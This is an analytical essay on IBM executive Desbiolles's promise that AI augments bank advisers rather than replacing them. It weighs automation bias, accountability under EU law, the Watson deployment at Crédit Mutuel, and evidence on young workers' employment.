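Marius Bertolucci, a management researcher at Aix-Marseille University, is more concerned with what happens before anything goes wrong. *Quand l'IA active les biais et la déresponsabilisation des décideurs* (Bertolucci, 2025) reviews research on managers and argues that software sold as a mere decision aid can turn them into "passive validators" who lose their sense of being accountable. Over time the firm's routines come to depend on the system, and the criteria it uses become hard to see. *L'IA et la décision* (Bertolucci, 2025) adds that calling AI a simple tool hides how much more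 autonomous it is than older decision aids.

This fits the money-laundering analysts who stopped considering their cases. It is a serious problem for Desbiolles, whose position depends on people using their critical judgment. A literature review can't establish how common the effect is, but there is evidence that firms can counter it. In a 2000 experiment that Cailleba cites, Linda Skitka and two colleagues found less automation bias among participants they held accountable for accuracy or overall performance.

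A bank that applies this finding carelessly will create the problem Elish describes. If it makes advisers answer for every recommendation but still gives them only ten minutes per client, they become a crumple zone, taking the blame for errors they had little time to catch. Accountability should make people more careful when they also have the time and authority to act on their doubts.

### IBM's 1979 rule

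Critics of automated decisions often use a page supposedly from a 1979 internal IBM training course against the company. The page states that "a computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer must never make a management decision.

The page may well be genuine, but nobody can now check it. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traces it to a picture that a Twitter user apparently first posted in February 2017. Someone had found the page among their father's work documents, and a flood destroyed it in 2019. IBM's archivist searched for it several times without success, but branch offices commonly produced material that nobody archived. Bonderud, in *AI decision-making* on IBM's website, attributes the line to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979" but gives no further source, so this isn't independent confirmation.

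A bank can let software make a decision and hold a named manager accountable for allowing it. So although nobody can fine or dismiss a computer, it doesn't follow that computers must never make decisions. In France, however, the data protection act excludes judicial decisions based on automated processing, as the CNIL (2024) notes.

Desbiolles evidently rejects the rule for business, since in 2022 he accepted that AI would decide some cases alone. He then needs a named manager to be responsible for those decisions, but he says only "we". Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed, warns that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability".

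Desbiolles's colleague Gabriel Rousseau, who works for IBM, has since become more specific about responsibility. In *Vers une gouvernance antifragile*, a talk in Paris, Rousseau and Hedeoud-Perrot (2026) argued that giving an AI agent a goal without something like a contract is merely hoping. They want firms to set out who does what, under which controls and with which responsibilities.

### What European law requires

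The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides duties between the provider, which develops an AI system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its work. For uses the Act classes as high-risk, the provider must manage risks, examine the training data for bias, document the system, and design it so that people can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias. The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

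Desbiolles could agree with most of this, as he also wants trained people to supervise the system and firms to govern it. But the Act places more responsibility on the developer than he does, since many of the provider's duties must be met before any adviser has taught the system anything. The Act leaves some room for his emphasis on the people who teach the system, because a bank that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, unless the provider planned and assessed those changes in advance.

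The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products, according to Leaseurope (2026), a federation of leasing companies. The amendment also extends the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A bank, for example, can't compare refusal rates by ethnic origin without data on ethnic origin.

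The high-risk list includes credit scoring of individuals and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not fraud detection or ordinary investment advice, so these duties do not protect the client with the share fund. Older EU investment law protects her better. It holds a bank fully responsible for checking that its advice suits the client, even when an automated system provides some or all of that advice.

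The German credit agency SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan, and a bank then grants or refuses it. In *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) announced its ruling that if banks give the score a determining role, the score is itself an automated decision, which data protection law prohibits in principle, with exceptions. The ruling challenges the claim that a machine only advises. Desbiolles made that claim about Watson, which he said supplies the evidence while a person decides.

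Boardman and Lölfing conclude in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that the credit agency must then comply with the rules on automated decisions. Clark and Grentzenberg (2023) say the ruling has significant implications for other firms whose customers rely on their scores. A vendor whose software runs inside the bank on the bank's own data is in a different position, because the bank would normally be making the automated decision. But the ruling makes it hard for either of them to rely on a human sign-off that has no effect on the decision.

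The new Product Liability Directive places the most responsibility on the developer. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and requires the manufacturer to compensate people for harm caused by a defect even if nobody was careless. Its preamble also addresses the problem that worried Matthias by stating that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

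The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. A patient injured by defective diagnostic software may therefore have a claim against its developer. The client who lost €15,000 has no such claim, and the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. She would normally have to seek compensation from the bank, which could then try to recover the money from the vendor if their contract allows it.

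## What does augmentation mean for jobs and skills?

A bank can keep a person responsible for every decision and still employ far fewer people. When Desbiolles assured Quebec's advisers that Watson would help them, he defended their role but did not say how many of them a bank would need. His 2019 warning that AI now reaches expert service work gives them more reason to worry.

In the article that contains the warning, Desbiolles even welcomed one case of replacement. As a partial answer to the shortage of data scientists, he said that neural networks could now build other neural networks, and cited an IBM product called NeuNetS. That helps a bank that can't find data scientists, but data scientists then face much the same prospect that the Quebec advisers feared.

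His remedy is education. He thinks schools, especially in Europe, are built on knowledge and calculation, the two fields where he says machines are outperforming people. He thinks people are much better than machines at teamwork, cooperation, critical thinking and empathy, and wants schools to give these more weight. He also says training at work must become a priority.

Desbiolles says he lobbied for these changes as a member of the Conseil de coopération économique (economic cooperation council), which he says addresses AI's effects on work and skills for the European Union. His membership does little to support his argument, because he is the only source for it and doesn't say what the council recommended.

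### Watson at Crédit Mutuel

Desbiolles worked on the Crédit Mutuel project himself, so it is a good test of the promise to advisers. The bank gave its final agreement in December 2015 and introduced the first tools in 2,800 branches in the first half of 2017. Frantz Rublé, an executive at the bank, described the tools in Annales des Mines' *L'intelligence artificielle* (2018).

The bank's 20,000 advisers received more than 300,000 emails a day, about 15 each. Watson sorted these by urgency and by what the customer wanted. If a customer asked for a transfer, Watson opened the right application, filled in some of the details and could suggest a reply. The adviser then approved the transfer.

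A second tool searched the bank's 52,000 internal documents. With the old search engine, an adviser whose customer asked "can my son drive my car?" had to know to type "occasional driver". With the new assistant, the adviser could enter the question as the customer asked it, add any missing details when prompted, and get one answer. Both tools fit the definition of augmentation, because the adviser still dealt with the customer and made the decision.

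Desbiolles had said in Quebec that each account manager teaches Watson what is correct, but at Crédit Mutuel the bank's specialists trained it, labelling an initial 10,000 emails. Advisers could send in comments, but specialists reviewed these before changing anything. The bank chose not to let the system learn directly from advisers because each had a different idea of what counts as urgent. Even two specialists interpreted the same email differently one time in five. The bank's choice was sensible, but it left individual advisers with little influence over the system.

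Rublé reports that the assistants answered satisfactorily in about two-thirds of cases, and that advisers found the right answer faster than with the old search engine in 60% of cases. IBM's *Expert service, 60% faster* claims that advisers could answer questions 60% faster. This is probably a misreading of the same figure, which measures how often advisers were faster rather than how much time they saved.

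Some of the gain may have come from clearer documents rather than from Watson. In 40% of cases, the specialists had to improve the documents that held the answers, and those improvements would also have helped advisers using the old search engine.

The bank makes larger claims about time saved. Crédit Mutuel Alliance Fédérale (2023), the largest grouping of the bank's regional federations, announced that its tools had freed time equal to nearly 1,600 full-time employees in 2022. Crédit Mutuel Alliance Fédérale (2024) said that AI had freed nearly a million hours in 2023. That equals only about 625 full-time jobs, since a full-time job in France is about 1,600 hours a year.

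Neither announcement explains the gap. The earlier figure may include ordinary software, since it covers time saved on signatures, which require little or no AI. The group's chairman, Nicolas Théry, also credited "AI and technology" for saving time equivalent to 1,600 jobs in a statement that IBM (2023) published. A million hours spread over the 25,000 advisers the group counted by then comes to 40 hours each, or less than an hour a week.

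Théry calls the saved time an investment, because advisers can use it to develop new business. We can't tell from these accounts whether the bank also ended up with fewer advisers. Rublé says 20,000 advisers used the tools in the first years, but the 2023 announcement gives 25,000. The total staff numbers aren't comparable, because the 77,000 reported in 2023 covers one grouping of federations and the 88,000 that Crédit Mutuel reported for 2025 covers the whole group.

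IBM does give one good reason why the jobs may have survived, which is that online inquiries were growing by 23% a year. At that rate they double in less than three and a half years, so even if Watson had taken over half the emails, the advisers would have had as many to answer as before by then.

Outside studies of French banks don't fill the gap. Blanc, Jullien and Dupuis (2017), in *L'intelligence artificielle dans la banque*, examined nine banking occupations for the sector's jobs observatory, whose steering committee includes employers and unions. They knew the subject was contentious and agreed with the committee to leave out AI's effect on the number of jobs, which they thought depended too much on regulation, the economy and each bank's strategy. They also left open what employees would do with any time they saved.

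Nearly nine years later, the Observatoire des métiers de la banque's *Étude sur les nouveaux modes de travail dans le secteur bancaire* (2026) reports that companies still struggle to put a value on AI. They don't include the saved time in their budgets, and they find it hard to know how employees use it. One human resources interviewee said that work went faster but contained more errors, so somebody had to look at it twice. Théry said his bank had measured its savings "very precisely", and it may have, but measuring the hours saved on emails doesn't show how advisers used them.

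### How helping every adviser can reduce their number

The number of advisers a bank needs depends on how much work there is and how much each of them can do:

advisers needed = total work ÷ work per adviser

Suppose a bank has 1,000 advisers and AI lets each do 25% more work. If customers want no more advice, the bank needs only 800 advisers, because 1,000 ÷ 1.25 = 800. If demand rises by 10%, it needs 880, and if demand rises by 25%, it needs all 1,000. In each case AI augments every adviser who remains and doesn't take over anybody's whole job.

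The bank can get down to 800 advisers without dismissing anyone. If 5% of its advisers leave each year and it hires no replacements, it will get there in under four and a half years. Desbiolles could truthfully tell everyone working there that Watson would not replace them. The people who lose out are those the bank would otherwise have hired.

Demand may well rise, since cheaper advice could reach people whose savings are too small to interest an adviser today, but it may rise much less than productivity. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a French Treasury study, describes the same two opposing effects and concludes that research can't yet determine which is larger.

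Augmenting one employee can also make a colleague's tasks obsolete, as IBM warned in 2023. At Crédit Mutuel, a plausible example, advisers who couldn't answer a question used to ring an internal support desk. The FO union's leaflet *Watson ou l'intelligence artificielle au service du business !* (2016) reproduces a notice asking staff to write down the questions they put to such desks, so that the bank could train Watson on them. The leaflet lists one desk, Gestel, among the groups most affected by the insurance assistant.

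An adviser who gets her answer from Watson is better equipped, and the desk loses a call. Harder questions still go to the desk, so it wouldn't disappear, but it would need fewer people unless the number of hard questions grew. (The leaflet came out before the launch, so it is evidence of what the union expected and can't show that any jobs went.)

Employees may be bad at predicting whether their own work will be automated. IBM describes a study of its own data science teams in which people in each role thought their work was too complex to automate, but tended to think that other people's work was easier. An adviser who believes Desbiolles's reassurance may be making the same mistake.

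IBM's management has discussed replacing jobs more directly than the company does in its published principle. In May 2023 its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg that IBM would slow or suspend hiring for back-office roles such as human resources. He said he could easily see AI and automation replacing 30% of about 26,000 such roles within five years, or about 7,800 jobs. Six months later IBM repeated its promise to augment people rather than replace them.

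Krishna told the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2025 that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred human resources employees, but that IBM's total employment had gone up because it had hired more programmers and salespeople. In February 2026 IBM's head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, announced that the company would triple entry-level hiring in the United States that year. She had rewritten the junior jobs to involve less routine coding and more contact with customers.

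These statements are compatible, since a company can shrink one department and expand another. But they are hard to reconcile with a promise never to replace anyone, and an employee whose human resources job disappears can't necessarily take one of the programming jobs.

### What has happened to hiring

The best evidence that employers are cutting back on juniors comes from the United States. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of their work AI could do, then compared their employment since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

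Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with a 15% shortfall a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

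The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Departures fell in both exposed and unexposed occupations, roughly as we would expect if employers were acting like the imaginary bank.

One result suggests that Desbiolles's distinction between augmentation and replacement matters for employment. Researchers used records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude to separate occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly helps a person do it. Employment fell for young people in the first group and was flat or rising in the second, particularly for experienced workers. However, records of Claude use are only a rough guide to what employers do with AI.

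The study doesn't establish that AI caused the decline. Young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell 18 percentage points behind their employment in the least exposed fifth. The gap halved to 9 points when the researchers controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation. When they also controlled for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero.

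Education might be a rival explanation, or AI might have its effect through education, since it is particularly good at what people learn from textbooks. Some of the differences began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in these payroll records than in national surveys. AI plausibly caused part of the decline, but nobody yet knows how much.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the US and the UK. In France, DG Trésor reports an apparent slowdown in young people's employment. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that studies using other data and methods have found varied results. They also note that a general hiring slowdown could hurt young people more in occupations exposed to AI, because more workers in those occupations start at 22 or later. Yet they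 found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, where starting age matters less.

Employers' expectations differ too. Genre and Parpais (2026) report from their survey of some 7,000 firms that 31% of French firms using generative AI had already seen productivity gains. The surveyed firms expected a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. But in a euro-area survey, Banque de France (2026) found that manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. This is weak evidence that AI creates jobs, because growing firms may have more money to spend on AI.

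The French survey's published results on AI use exclude financial firms, the ones Desbiolles talks about. The only hint about them comes from DG Trésor, which finds that the first redundancies attributed to AI are mainly in finance and IT. It adds that companies sometimes blame AI for redundancies they make for other reasons.

### Are people still ahead where he said they were?

Some of the 2019 list is now outdated. In a study published in 2023, John Ayers and colleagues took 195 questions that patients had posted on a public forum and had health professionals compare doctors' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. The raters judged 45% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic or very empathetic, compared with under 5% of the doctors'. The doctors were volunteers typing short replies, so this is hardly a fair test of a consultation, but it resembles the work of a bank adviser answering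 15 emails a day.

People still seem to want empathy from a person. In a study by Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025), participants rated AI-written replies as more empathetic when they were led to believe that a human had written them. A widow closing her husband's account may prefer an adviser even if software would word the letter better. Desbiolles's conclusion can still hold in such cases, but it now depends on what customers value rather than on what machines can't do.

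Desbiolles picked the right skill in critical thinking, but he underestimated how hard it would be to keep. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. These self-reports can't establish cause, but they are consistent with the example of the money-laundering analysts who stopped considering their cases.

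AI can also complete much more of a professional's work than it could in 2019. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When researchers introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent did so on 2.5% of projects, and later agents have scored higher.

The index tests finished work, so it does not measure teamwork or the handling of a difficult client. But producing work a client would accept takes more than knowledge and calculation. The rise supports Desbiolles's claim that AI reaches expert service work, but it also makes it harder to believe that people will stay well ahead of AI in the other abilities such work requires.

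Desbiolles is right that schools should teach people to work together and question what they are told. But people need to know something about a subject to question a machine's answer, so this is no reason for schools to teach less knowledge. The adviser with the 62-year-old client could spot the bad recommendation only if she knew why a share fund is risky over two years. Someone who can't estimate a percentage won't notice a misplaced decimal point in a loan offer.

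His call for training at work is the stronger part of his proposal, and the American payroll study helps explain why. Employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge people can write down and teach, but grew faster among experienced workers in occupations that rely on what people learn through practice and from mentors. Schools can't provide much of this practical knowledge, and employers can provide it only to people they have hired.

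Simple questions are also good practice for beginners, and they are the first that a system like Watson answers. A bank that wants experienced advisers in ten years could have its trainees answer some customers' emails before seeing the suggested reply. That would use part of the hour a week that the software saves.
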